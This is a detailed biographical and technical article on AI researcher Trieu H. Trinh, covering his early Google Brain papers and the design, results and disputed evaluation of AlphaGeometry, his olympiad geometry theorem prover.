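# Trieu H. Trinh: from Google Brain to AlphaGeometry and Google DeepMind

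## Studies in Ho Chi Minh City and first research at Google Brain, 2013–2019

Trieu H. Trinh (Trịnh Hoàng Triều in Vietnamese order, family name first) is a Vietnamese artificial intelligence researcher. He is the first author of AlphaGeometry, a program that proves geometry theorems. In January 2024, its results came close to those of human gold medallists on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which pre-university students work on six problems and compete for gold, silver and bronze medals.

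Nearly all of Trinh's work involves neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values ("weights") that training tunes on examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, including text in a formal language. Its predictions also give a probability for any whole sentence, and Trinh used these probabilities in 2018. Pretraining is a first round of training on plentiful data without human labels, such as web pages or unsorted photographs. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a particular task, usually with a smaller set of examples that people have labeled with the right answers.

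Trinh published his first research at Google Brain, a deep-learning team that Google started in 2011. DeepMind, founded in 2010, was then a separate laboratory under the same parent company. The two became one unit on 20 April 2023, according to a note to staff from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published that day (Google DeepMind, 2023). Trinh's colleagues who appear under Google Brain in 2018 therefore appear under Google DeepMind in 2024.

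### University and Darkflow

Trinh enjoyed geometry at school but did not think he was good enough for the national competition, according to *Vietnamese scientists build Olympian AI math model* (Doan, 2024). In 2013 he entered the Advanced Programme in Computer Science at VNUHCM-University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City. According to the university, he was the top entrant in Block A1, the entrance-examination group for mathematics, physics and English. He went on several exchange programmes, did internships in Canada in his second year and in Japan in his third, and received an outstanding mark for his graduation thesis.

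Trinh's first widely used work was a piece of software. In August 2016, about a year before he left for Google, he started a project called yolotf on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later renamed it Darkflow. It was based on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which locates and names the objects in a picture in one pass through a neural network, fast enough for live video. YOLO's developers had built it in their own framework, Darknet, while many other programmers used TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks. Darkflow reads two Darknet files, one listing the network's layers and the other containing its trained weights, and builds the same network in TensorFlow. For each object, it outputs a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the corners of a box.

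Earlier conversions by other people handled only a few fixed versions of the network and could run it but not train it. Training also requires the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a prediction is, and YOLO's is laborious to rebuild because it covers positions, confidence and labels at once. Trinh rebuilt it, so users could retrain the detector on their own objects. To detect three kinds of object, a user edited a list of labels and gave the last convolutional layer 5 × (3 + 5) = 40 outputs per position, covering five candidate boxes with three class scores, four coordinates and a confidence value each. Users could also export the finished network to a phone.

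By April 2025 the project had 6,146 stars (user bookmarks) and 2,066 forks (copies for further development), according to the software index ecosyste.ms. Stars measure interest more than use. Better evidence of use is that the documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, listed Darkflow as a requirement for converting the first two versions of YOLO. For the third version, it linked to another developer's code. Darkflow's instructions cover only versions 1 and 2, and the project has not kept up with later ones.

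### The residency at Google

The university dates Trinh's entry to Google's "artificial intelligence research programme" to July 2017, when he was 22. This was the Google Brain Residency, which footnotes in both of his 2018 papers identify as the programme in which he did the work. The date also fits *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017), which welcomed a new class of 35 residents in the second week of that month.

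The residency was a twelve-month way into machine-learning research for people with qualifications ranging from a first degree to a doctorate, as Dean and Phillips (2017) explained in *Google Brain Residency Program*. The programme was later renamed, and Google Research's page for applicants, *Google AI Residency Program*, compared it to a year of a master's or doctoral course. Residents chose projects from a list or proposed their own, and their choice determined their mentors. Trinh stayed on after his year ended in mid-2018, and his June 2019 paper still lists Google Brain as his affiliation.

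Two colleagues at Google Brain, both also from Vietnam, became his regular co-authors. Quoc Le was a founding member of the team and one of the three inventors of sequence-to-sequence learning, a 2014 method that became a basis of machine translation. Thang Luong finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2016, and his work on attention, a technique for weighting the parts of a network's input, went into Google Translate the following year, according to Google Research's *Thang Luong*. Both later worked on AlphaGeometry.

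### Learning from unlabelled data

Between March 2018 and June 2019, Trinh released three papers as first author. In all three, a network learns from unlabelled data. The method for commonsense questions uses no labelled training examples, while the methods for long sequences and images use unlabelled data to improve a network that also learns from labelled examples.

The work on long sequences concerned recurrent networks, which process one element at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. To train them, the computer traces each error back through all the earlier steps. Over thousands of steps, the correction signal tends to shrink toward zero or grow out of control, and the storage needed for the intermediate states increases with the length of the sequence. Engineers can stop the tracing after a few hundred steps, but then the final error can't be used to train the network on the earlier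 part of the sequence.

Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*, added a side task. (The other authors were Andrew Dai, Luong and Le, and the paper appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.) At a random point in the sequence, a small extra network starts from the current state of the memory and tries either to reconstruct a stretch that came earlier or to predict the stretch that comes next. No person has to label anything, because the sequence itself contains the right answer. Training first reduces the error on this side task alone and then reduces the sum

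L = L_supervised + L_auxiliary,

where L_supervised is the error on the labelled task and L_auxiliary is the average error per element on the sampled stretches. The idea is that a memory good enough to rebuild the recent past at many points will still hold useful information at the end, so that the labelled task needs only a short trace back.

The researchers tested the network by feeding it images pixel by pixel and having it classify each image at the end. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each image made a sequence of 1,024 steps. A standard recurrent network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, reached 58.8% accuracy with full tracing. Adding the reconstruction task raised this to 72.2%, or 65.9% with tracing limited to 300 steps. The effect was largest on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With the 300-step limit, the standard network reached only 11.3%, hardly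 better than chance, because the last pixels of a digit image are mostly blank. Reconstruction raised this to 96.4%. Trinh and colleagues also tested sequences of up to about 16,000 pixels, made from photographs of dogs. The standard network fell to chance level at around 9,000 steps and exceeded the memory of a single graphics processor beyond 12,000. The network with the reconstruction task lost almost no accuracy between 12,000 and 16,000 steps, although its accuracy on this hard set was low throughout.

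The paper also compared Trinh's recurrent networks with a small Transformer, a design introduced in 2017 that relates all positions of a sequence to one another through attention instead of passing a memory along. The Transformer beat Trinh's best network on MNIST, by 98.9% to 98.4%, and on a version with scrambled pixels, by 97.9% to 95.2%. It did worse than Trinh's network on CIFAR10, where it scored 62.2%, and on the longest sequences. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most large language models, which has removed much of the need for the paper's method.

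With Le alone, Trinh turned to commonsense questions, which had too few labelled examples to train on. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) addresses the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that grammar cannot resolve. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A person knows that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if "big" were changed to "small".

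Their method puts each candidate in the place of the pronoun, which gives one sentence ending "because the trophy is too big" and another ending "because the suitcase is too big". A language model trained on ordinary text then assigns a probability to each, and the more probable sentence supplies the answer. Scoring the whole sentence has a flaw, however. If "trophy" is a rarer word than "suitcase" in the training text, the sentence with the trophy loses probability for a reason that has nothing to do with size. Trinh and Le therefore preferred a partial score, which covers only the words after the candidate:

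P(is too big | … because the trophy) against P(is too big | … because the suitcase).

The score now depends only on how well "is too big" follows from each version, not on how rare the candidate is. With one of their models, this change corrected 64 of the 102 mistakes that whole-sentence scoring had made.

On the standard set of 273 questions, 14 language models together scored 63.7%, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system and 50% for guessing. On a test of that size, luck could plausibly produce the earlier score but is very unlikely to produce 63.7%, or about 174 right answers. Trinh and Le trained four of the models on nearly a million web documents, selected because their wording overlapped most with the test questions (without the answers). Without those four models, the result was 61.5%. On an easier set of 60 questions, a group of five models scored 70.0% against an earlier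 66.7%, a difference of two questions.

Trinh and Le also compared the two versions of each sentence word by word to find where the probabilities diverged most, which in the trophy sentence was at "big". Among 178 questions that their models got right, the word that determines the answer was one of the two most divergent words in 115 cases. They took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". That reading is generous, since a model could show the same pattern if it had only learned which nouns and adjectives tend to occur together.

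Later the same year, Saba (2018) alleged in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* that the paper had three serious flaws, and denied that data-driven methods could be serious models of the reasoning that language understanding requires. Trinh and Le's result was too weak to refute him, since more than a third of the answers were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-2, a larger language model, passed 70% on the same 273 questions in early 2019, and later models exceeded 90%. Those scores show how well a model trained on text can do on this test, but they do not settle whether it reasons in the sense Saba meant.

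In *Selfie*, Trinh, Luong and Le (2019) adapted pretraining from text to images. BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, learns by predicting hidden words. It can choose each word from a finite vocabulary, but there is no such list for pieces of a photograph, and a model trained to predict exact pixels is penalised for harmless differences, such as a slightly shifted edge. *Selfie* avoids this problem by having the model choose the missing piece from several candidates.

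They cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 49 square patches and hid a quarter or a half of them. One network turns every patch, visible or hidden, into a list of numbers. An attention network condenses the visible patches into a single summary, to which the method adds a code for the location of one gap, and the result is a query *v*. The hidden patches, with number lists *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, are the candidates for that gap. The probability of candidate *i* is

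exp(*v*·*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*·*h*ⱼ),

so the candidate whose numbers agree best with the query gets the highest value. Training raises the probability of the true patch. The wrong candidates come from the same picture, which makes them hard to rule out by colour or style alone. Afterwards the researchers moved the patch network into ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fine-tuned it on labelled pictures.

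The main test used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled training photographs. Trinh and colleagues pretrained on all the pictures without labels and then varied the share of labels available for fine-tuning:

| Share of labels | Accuracy without pretraining | Accuracy with Selfie |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.6% | 46.7% |
| 10% | 59.6% | 61.9% |
| 20% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| 100% | 76.9% | 77.0% |

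The large gain of 11 points with 5% of the labels nearly disappears when every picture is labeled. Pretraining also didn't reliably help when labels were scarce. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the labels, accuracy was 75.9% with or without it, which seems to conflict with the paper's claim of consistent improvement across all settings. The paper also acknowledges that the pretrained networks transferred poorly from ImageNet to CIFAR and that the result with all labels took extra tuning.

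According to a note in the paper, the three authors contributed equally, so Trinh's position as first author does not indicate a larger share of the work. The dblp bibliography *Trieu H. Trinh* lists *Selfie* and the commonsense paper only as preprints. Other methods from papers Luong co-wrote soon far exceeded *Selfie*'s 77.0% on ImageNet, reaching 88.4% with 300 million extra unlabelled images and then 90.2% in 2021, according to Google Research.

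## Doctoral work at New York University and the making of AlphaGeometry, 2019–2024

Trinh had the idea for AlphaGeometry in 2019, while looking for a thesis topic at New York University (NYU). According to Doan, he went back to the geometry he had liked at school and planned to start with a program for simple problems. Luong and Le, his co-authors from Google Brain, took an interest, and from 2021 he worked at Google again. Doan names Google DeepMind, but before the merger this was presumably Google Brain. The program went through ten versions before it solved its first problems, by July 2022. Three months later it solved one from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Nature* on 17 January as *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*.

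During the same years Trinh worked on Vietnamese-language models with Long Phan and others. In 2022 they released ViT5, a Transformer pretrained to generate Vietnamese text, and MTet, an English-Vietnamese translation project. Trinh was the last of four authors on ViT5 and the second of eight on MTet. dblp also lists a paper on using machine translation to bring biomedical knowledge into Vietnamese.

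### The thesis and the co-authors

Trinh's thesis is called *Olympiad-level Geometry Theorem Proving without Human Demonstrations*. NYU Computer Science's *Theses & Reports* lists it under 2024, with He He as adviser. Its abstract is nearly the same as the *Nature* paper's, except that Trinh calls the program G0.

Sources disagree on whether he already held the degree when the paper came out. Doan wrote on 18 January 2024 that he did. NYU Courant's short news item *AlphaGeometry* calls him a "doctoral student" in one sentence and "Dr. Trinh" in the next. In March, Harvard CMSA's notice for a talk he gave there, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), still listed him at both Google DeepMind and NYU. He may have defended in early January and formally received the degree later, which would fit all these accounts, but the NYU listing gives only the year.

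He He is a computer scientist at NYU who works on natural-language processing. Yuhuai (Tony) Wu was a researcher at Google and later co-founded xAI. Wu had already co-written INT, a benchmark of inequality problems for theorem provers, and Meliad, the code library that the AlphaGeometry team used to train its language model.

Trinh's contribution is fairly clear. The idea was his, and his thesis presents the same system and main results under his name alone. The day after publication, he wrote in a discussion among users of the proof language Lean, opened by van Doorn (2024), that he had collected the test problems, translated them by hand, and asked a human expert to grade some of the solutions.

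### Why geometry needs extra points

The difficulty Trinh set out to solve appears in a schoolbook theorem, which states that if AB = AC in a triangle ABC, the angles at B and C are equal. To prove it, AlphaGeometry first runs its symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from given ones by fixed logical and algebraic rules. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC and stops without proving that the angles are equal.

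The language model then proposes a new point, D, the midpoint of the base BC. The engine starts again with two more facts, that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and the shared side AD), so they are congruent and ∠ABD = ∠ACD. Because D lies on BC, these are the two angles in the theorem, which completes the proof.

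The midpoint is an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that is not in the problem but is added to make a proof possible. Choosing one is hard to automate because there is no limit to the points one could add, and each addition can lead to further ones. Researchers have worked on automating the choice since 1959. Earlier programs relied on rules of thumb written by people. For example, if OA and OB were perpendicular and equal in length, a program would extend AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA.

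AlphaGeometry learns its constructions from examples instead. Human proofs could not supply enough examples, because few geometry proofs exist in general formal languages such as Lean, and specialised geometry languages can't express many human solutions, such as those that use complex numbers. Trinh and colleagues therefore relied on synthetic data, which is training examples generated by a program. They call AlphaGeometry a neuro-symbolic system because a neural network proposes steps and a symbolic engine derives and checks the consequences.

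### The symbolic engine

The engine has two parts. The first is a deductive database, a method that Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000. Each of its rules has the form

Q(x) ← P₁(x), …, Pₖ(x),

which means that if statements P₁ to Pₖ hold for certain points x, then Q holds for them too. The statements are of the kind "these three points lie on one line" or "these two segments are equal". The program applies the rules again and again until nothing new comes out. The full set of facts it reaches in this way is the deduction closure.

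Rules of this kind are poor at the bookkeeping of angles, lengths and ratios that fills many olympiad proofs. The second part, algebraic reasoning, turns such facts into linear equations. Write s(AB) for the angle between line AB and a fixed direction. Then ∠ABC = ∠XYZ becomes

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ).

Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear, so AB : CD = EF : GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The program puts the coefficients of all the equations into one table and simplifies it by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems. Trinh and colleagues give the example of three known equations, a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e. Adding the first two gives 2d = 2b, so b = d, which is not one of the three known equations.

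The two parts take turns. If the database derives that AB is parallel to CD, the algebra gets a new row setting the directions of the two lines equal, and any equalities that follow go back to the database. This continues until neither part adds anything, usually after a few seconds and at most a few minutes on ordinary processors. Trinh and colleagues extended existing methods in both parts, and they present the combination, with its procedure for tracing proofs backwards, as a new contribution, which the test results support.

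### Generating the training data

The team made training examples by running the engine on random diagrams. A sampling program built each diagram one object at a time (a triangle, then perhaps the centre of a circle, then a point at a given angle), so the conditions could not contradict one another. The program drew nearly a billion sets of starting conditions and used no human-written problems.

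For each diagram, the engine computes the deduction closure and records which earlier facts led to each new one. Any fact in the closure can serve as a theorem. A traceback procedure starts from the chosen fact, N, and follows the record back to P, the starting conditions that N needs. The steps in between, G(N), are the proof. One random diagram can produce many theorems this way.

Finding the shortest route from a conclusion back to its premises is hard. For algebraic steps, the program searches for the smallest set of known equations that add up to the conclusion. For facts about points on a common line or circle, an exact search would take too long, so it uses a good approximation. It then reruns the engine with groups of the extra points removed, to find which ones the theorem doesn't need.

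The next step produces the auxiliary constructions. Some of the conditions in P define objects that the proof uses but the conclusion N doesn't mention. The program moves these conditions out of the problem statement and into the proof. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a triangle ABC whose altitudes from B and C meet at H. The conclusion is that HA is perpendicular to BC. The diagram also contains D and E, the points where those two altitudes meet the opposite sides. The theorem can be stated without D and E, but a proof can use them to find circles through four points and carry angles from one circle to the other. In the training example, the solution therefore begins by constructing D and E.

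The program never has to invent a clever construction to produce an example of one. It starts from a diagram that already contains the extra points, then leaves them out of the problem statement. Trinh and colleagues call the part moved out of the statement the "dependency difference".

Generating the data took 72 hours on 100,000 processors and produced about 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which 9 million contain at least one auxiliary construction. Most of the proofs are short. Only about 0.05% are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad test, although the longest has 247 steps. The team found none of the test problems in the data, but it found nearly 20 from an older collection of well-known theorems and moderately difficult exercises. This suggests that random sampling covers familiar geometry fairly well but harder geometry thinly.

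### Training and search

The language model is a Transformer with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. It reads each example as a single string containing the premises, the conclusion and the proof. Pretraining uses all 100 million generated proofs, including those the engine could have found alone. Fine-tuning uses only the nine million with auxiliary constructions, because the model is used only to suggest these during a search.

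When AlphaGeometry receives a problem, the engine runs first. If it fails, the model writes one construction, such as "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram". The engine recomputes the closure with X included, and the cycle repeats until the engine reaches the conclusion or the search reaches 16 rounds.

A single bad suggestion could ruin such a search, so the program uses beam search to follow many lines at once. The model proposes 32 continuations for each partial solution, and the program keeps the 512 partial solutions that the model scores highest. In the main test, the model ran on four GPUs per problem, and the engine ran on a pool of 10,000 CPUs shared by all the problems. When the program finds a proof, it again tries to remove unnecessary points before printing it.

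### The olympiad test

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on IMO-AG-30, a set of 30 geometry problems they adapted from the olympiads of 2000 to 2022. It solved 25 of them.

| Method | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing full proofs | 0 |
| Gröbner bases (algebraic) | 4 |
| Deductive database alone | 7 |
| Wu's method (algebraic) | 10 |
| Deductive database with algebraic reasoning | 14 |
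| The same engine with GPT-4's constructions | 15 |
| The same engine with human-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Wu's method, which the mathematician Wen-Tsün Wu (no relation to the co-author) introduced in 1978, was the best earlier system in this comparison. It turns a diagram into polynomial equations and can in principle decide every problem in the set, but it doesn't produce a proof that a person could follow. The team counted a problem as solved by Wu's method if an existing implementation finished within 48 hours. Other researchers later disputed its score of 10.

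The neural network accounts for only part of the rise from 10 to 25. The new engine solves 14 problems alone, four more than Wu's method, and 18 with the older rules of thumb for adding points. The fair measure of the learned constructions' contribution is therefore the gap between 18 and 25. That gap is still large, given that the team ran the 18-problem system on 250 parallel processors for an hour and a half per problem to match AlphaGeometry's computing budget. When GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model at the time, supplied the constructions, the engine solved 15 problems, only one more than it solved alone.

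The system solved four fewer problems without pretraining and two fewer without fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues infer that a model suggests better constructions when it has also learned what the engine can derive without help. The system was less sensitive to scale. It still solved 21 problems when the team used a fifth of the training data, cut the beam from 512 to 8, or cut the search from 16 rounds to two. Most of the problems it could solve therefore needed little search.

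AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of a broader set of 231 problems, which included textbook exercises and famous theorems. The engine with rules of thumb solved 92.2%, and Wu's method solved 75%. Much of that set was evidently too easy to separate the better systems, so the olympiad problems are the more informative test.

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024), the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the 30 problems. The team calculated the human figures by converting contest marks, which run from 0 to 7, into fractions of a problem, so 4 marks count as 0.57. AlphaGeometry scored either 0 or 1 on each problem. The contestants also had to read the problems in ordinary language, while the program received them in a formal translation.

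Trinh and Luong add that AlphaGeometry solved its 25 problems within the olympiad's time limit, but that depends on the hardware. The *Nature* team measured how long the engine and the model took, then calculated how many processors AlphaGeometry would need to solve each problem in time.

AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems in each of the 2000 and 2015 contests. Trinh sent the solutions to the coach of the United States team, who recommended full marks. Two complete solutions are worth 14 of the 42 points, enough for a bronze medal in either year.

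### The 109-step proof

The hardest of the 2015 solutions was for Problem 3. The problem starts with an acute triangle ABC with AB longer than AC, its circumscribed circle, and H, the point where the altitudes meet. F is the foot of the altitude from A, and M is the midpoint of BC. Points Q and K lie on the circle so that the angles HQA and HKQ are right angles. The task is to prove that the circle through K, Q and H touches the circle through F, K and M.

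AlphaGeometry's proof adds three points and takes 109 steps. It is long partly because the program has more elementary tools than a trained contestant and must spell out much that a person would cover with one known theorem. Luong showed the proof to Lê Bá Khánh Trình, who had won a gold medal with a perfect score in 1979. He admired its simple principles but felt it lacked a certain beauty, Luong told Doan.

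Of the problems AlphaGeometry solved, the three on which human contestants scored lowest (this one and the sixth problems of 2000 and 2019) required its longest proofs. Among problems on which contestants averaged more than half marks, proof length was unrelated to human scores.

AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 1 of 2004 proved a more general result than the team had asked for. The traceback procedure showed that the proof never used the condition that a point O is the midpoint of BC, so the translated theorem holds for other positions of O as well. The original problem also requires a proof that another point, P, lies between B and C, but AlphaGeometry proved only that P is on the line BC.

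### What the program could not handle

As that missing condition shows, the engine's rules cannot state inequalities, such as one point lying between two others or an angle being less than 120 degrees. Trinh explained the consequences for Problem 2 of 2002 in the discussion that van Doorn started. Contestants had to show that a point is the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. The translation requires only a proof that the point is either that centre or the centre of one of the three circles that touch the triangle from outside. Trinh had also split the task into two entries, one for each angle bisector on which the point must lie.

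A person had to translate each olympiad problem into AlphaGeometry's formal language before the program could attempt it. That language could express only 75% of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, even excluding combinatorial geometry. AlphaGeometry couldn't handle geometric inequalities, algebra, number theory or combinatorics. Since an olympiad usually has two geometry problems among its six, the program could attempt about a third of a contest. Its successor, described in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), was also limited to geometry.

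Trinh and colleagues thought the method could extend to other fields. Each field would need a formal description of its objects, a way to generate random premises, an engine that derives their consequences, and a traceback procedure for that engine. They worked through an inequality from the 1964 olympiad to show how it would fit this scheme. They noted that even the formal descriptions were at an early stage for combinatorics.

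## How AlphaGeometry was received: press, prizes and technical objections, 2024–2025

Press coverage began on 17 January 2024, the day the *Nature* paper appeared. The New York Times ran a feature by Siobhan Roberts, which NYU Courant mentioned in a news item about Trinh. In *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems*, published in Fortune, Kahn (2024) credited the company's scientists without naming any of them. The team had generated its training data from random diagrams, but Kahn wrongly described the data as 100 million variations on olympiad questions. Training on such variations would have made the program's test much easier.

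In Scientific American's April 2024 issue, Manon Bischoff's article *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* named Trinh as the team's leader and described the data correctly. Bischoff also consulted Peter Scholze, who has won the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics) and three olympiad golds. He found the method plausible and "in some ways similar to the training of participants".

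### What Trinh and others said about the work

Trinh's fullest remarks to the press are in Doan's article for the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress. He traced the project to his school years, when he "loved to solve geometric problems". He told Doan that the program could guide high-school students through geometry problems, and that it could generate high-quality data without human examples, which systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini could not yet do. Junyan Xu, a participant in van Doorn's discussion among Lean users, noted, however, that existing olympiad problems may still have influenced how the researchers designed the data generator.

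Google DeepMind's announcement included praise from two former olympiad gold medallists. Ngô Bảo Châu, also a Fields medallist, compared olympiad geometry to chess because each step allows fairly few sensible moves, but he still found it "stunning that they could make it work". Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who had assessed some of the solutions for the team, told Trinh and Luong that the output was "both verifiable and clean". He contrasted AlphaGeometry, which uses angles and similar triangles as students do, with a hypothetical program that would work through pages of coordinate algebra. Luong told Doan that Lê Bá Khánh Trình, who had found the 109-step proof lacking in a certain beauty, also wanted a solution to have "soul" and its parts to connect.

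The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the results "stunning and breathtaking", according to the London Institute's *AI at the Olympiad*. But Mikhail Burtsev, a scientist at the institute, told the Financial Times that discovering new mathematics would be a "steeper challenge".

### Bronze, silver or nearly gold

Reports differed on AlphaGeometry's medal level. Doan compared it to a bronze medallist, Kahn rated it almost equal to gold medallists, and a year later Scientific American's *Google's AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math* described its level as silver.

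The bronze rating is based on whole olympiads, since AlphaGeometry's geometry marks would have been enough for bronze in 2000 and 2015. The other two ratings are based on geometry alone. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 test problems, which put it between the average silver medallist, at 22.9, and the average gold medallist, at 25.9. Doan's opening sentence mixed the two measures by saying that the program solved geometry problems as well as a bronze medallist, although bronze medallists averaged only 19.3.

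The choice of problems also affects the result. The 30 are problems that AlphaGeometry's formal language can express. Chervonyi and colleagues later counted all 45 geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 entries, and treated those the program could not express as unsolved:

| | The 30 selected problems | All 50 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 27.1 |
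| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |

On the full set, AlphaGeometry was therefore about level with an average bronze medallist in geometry too.

The day after publication, Trinh wrote in the Lean discussion that he had meant the comparison with humans only to give an intuitive sense of the program's level. He regretted that the press had focused on it instead of on the comparison with other programs, and added that this was "our own doing".

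### Prize and talks

On 11 January 2025, Trinh received a Bronze Prize for his NYU thesis in the first SIU Prize for Computer Science. Saigon International University (SIU) created the award for Vietnamese and Vietnamese-origin researchers with doctorates. The first round drew more than 100 nominations from 19 countries and territories. Pham Huu Dang Nhat of Cardiff University also won a bronze. The third-place award was worth 600 million dong (about $23,650) and came with a silver medallion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Scientist from US university wins computer science award in Vietnam* (2025).

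Trinh presented AlphaGeometry at Harvard on 20 March 2024, at the Vietnamese research company VinAI on 5 July, and at his old university's summer school on 23 July. According to VinAI's notice, he aims to build computers that "can help accelerate scientific and technological progress". He did not discuss AI risk or governance in Doan's article or the Lean discussion, and the notices for his talks do not mention either.

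### Disputes over the score and the proofs

The first detailed criticism came from the Lean users, who are used to having a computer check every step of a proof. Heather Macbeth, who had read the paper before publication, thought the score should be closer to 21 of 32 than 25 of 30. She objected to four of the solved problems. In two, the translation kept only one direction of an "if and only if" statement. In a third, contestants had to prove that a certain point exists, but the translation specified the point. In the fourth, the program solved one of two parts and received credit for a whole problem. She also listed five omitted problems that the language could probably express. Macbeth still considered the result impressive and said the system would generally solve an olympiad's easier geometry problem.

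The translation of Problem 2 of 2002 left out a condition on an angle, and Joseph Myers added that a contestant who ignored that condition could get at most 6 of the 7 marks. These objections mainly affect the comparison with people, since the other programs in the *Nature* test received the same translations.

A more serious question was whether the engine's logic is sound, meaning it can never derive a false statement from true ones. Many geometry theorems hold only if certain points are distinct or do not lie on one line. Julien Narboux pointed to AlphaGeometry's rule that the line through the midpoints of AB and AC is parallel to BC, which requires B and C to be different points. Mirek Olšák, who later co-wrote the AlphaGeometry2 paper, explained that the program takes facts about the arrangement of points from a numerical drawing. Its proofs therefore can't be translated directly into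 a system such as Lean.

This reliance can cause errors when a problem allows more than one drawing. *Newclid* (2024), a paper on a replacement for AlphaGeometry's engine, examined the published proof of Problem 2 of 2009. The definition of point D allows two positions, and the program had drawn only one. With D in the other position, one step of the proof is false under any formal definition of angles. The paper also found that the engine could print different proofs of the same problem on different runs, and that the proofs didn't state which rule justified each step.

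*Euclean* (2026) repeats the complaint about drawings and also calls one of the engine's basic rules invalid, an objection that seems mistaken. Under this rule, if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, then AB makes the same angle at P as at Q. With ordinary angles, this can fail when P and Q are on opposite sides of AB, because the two angles then add up to 180 degrees. But AlphaGeometry uses directed angles, which measure the turn from one line to another and ignore half-turns, and for these the rule is a standard theorem when the points are distinct.

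Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found a gap in AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 from the 2020 Olympiad. One step treats the angle between NO and NM as equal to the angle between NO and NE. That requires M, N and E to lie on one line, which the proof never establishes. They suspected a programming mistake and reduced AlphaGeometry's score from 25 to 24. Trinh and Luong had written that a computer checked every solution, but the gap suggests that the printed proofs also needed a human check.

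### The strength of Wu's method

In the *Nature* test, Wu's algebraic method solved 10 problems. Within days, Narboux asked which implementation the team had used, since software for polynomials had improved greatly. In April 2024, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran the test and found that the method solved 15, as they reported in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*.

They translated the problems by hand for JGEX, an existing geometry program, and ran it on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. JGEX lacked the constructions needed for four of the 30 problems, so they could attempt only 26, of which they solved 15. Fourteen of the solutions took less than five seconds each, and the other took three minutes. On the other 11 problems, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes. The *Nature* team had allowed up to 48 hours per problem, so its lower figure can't be due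 to a lack of time. The difference more likely comes from the software or the translations.

Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, without the language model, and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. The two solved 21 problems between them, four fewer than the full AlphaGeometry. Wu's method solved two problems that AlphaGeometry could not, Problem 3 of 2021 and one part of Problem 1 of 2008. Together, AlphaGeometry and Wu's method solved 27, more than the average gold medallist.

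AlphaGeometry's lead of four problems understates the language model's contribution to this comparison. The totals imply that AlphaGeometry solved six problems that neither Wu's method nor the engine could solve, and that Wu's method solved two that AlphaGeometry could not. The combined total of 21 also depends partly on Trinh's own work, because his team's engine solves 14 of those problems alone. Even so, Wu's method was clearly much stronger than the *Nature* comparison suggested, and it needed far less computing power.

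### Random points and better rules of thumb

Duan and colleagues questioned whether the language model was necessary. Their program, HAGeo, has a symbolic engine similar in design to AlphaGeometry's but no neural network. If the engine fails on a problem, the program adds points in up to six rounds, runs the engine again, and repeats this with new points up to 4,096 times. With points chosen at random, it solved 25 of the 30 problems.

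HAGeo's rules of thumb raised this to 28. The program calculates the coordinates of possible new points and looks for coincidences. For instance, the midpoint of a segment becomes a candidate if it lies on an existing circle. The program does the same with reflections, feet of perpendiculars, and places where at least three lines or circles meet. It then picks at random among the candidates. The older rules in the *Nature* test, which solved 18 problems, followed fixed patterns and did not search the drawing for such coincidences.

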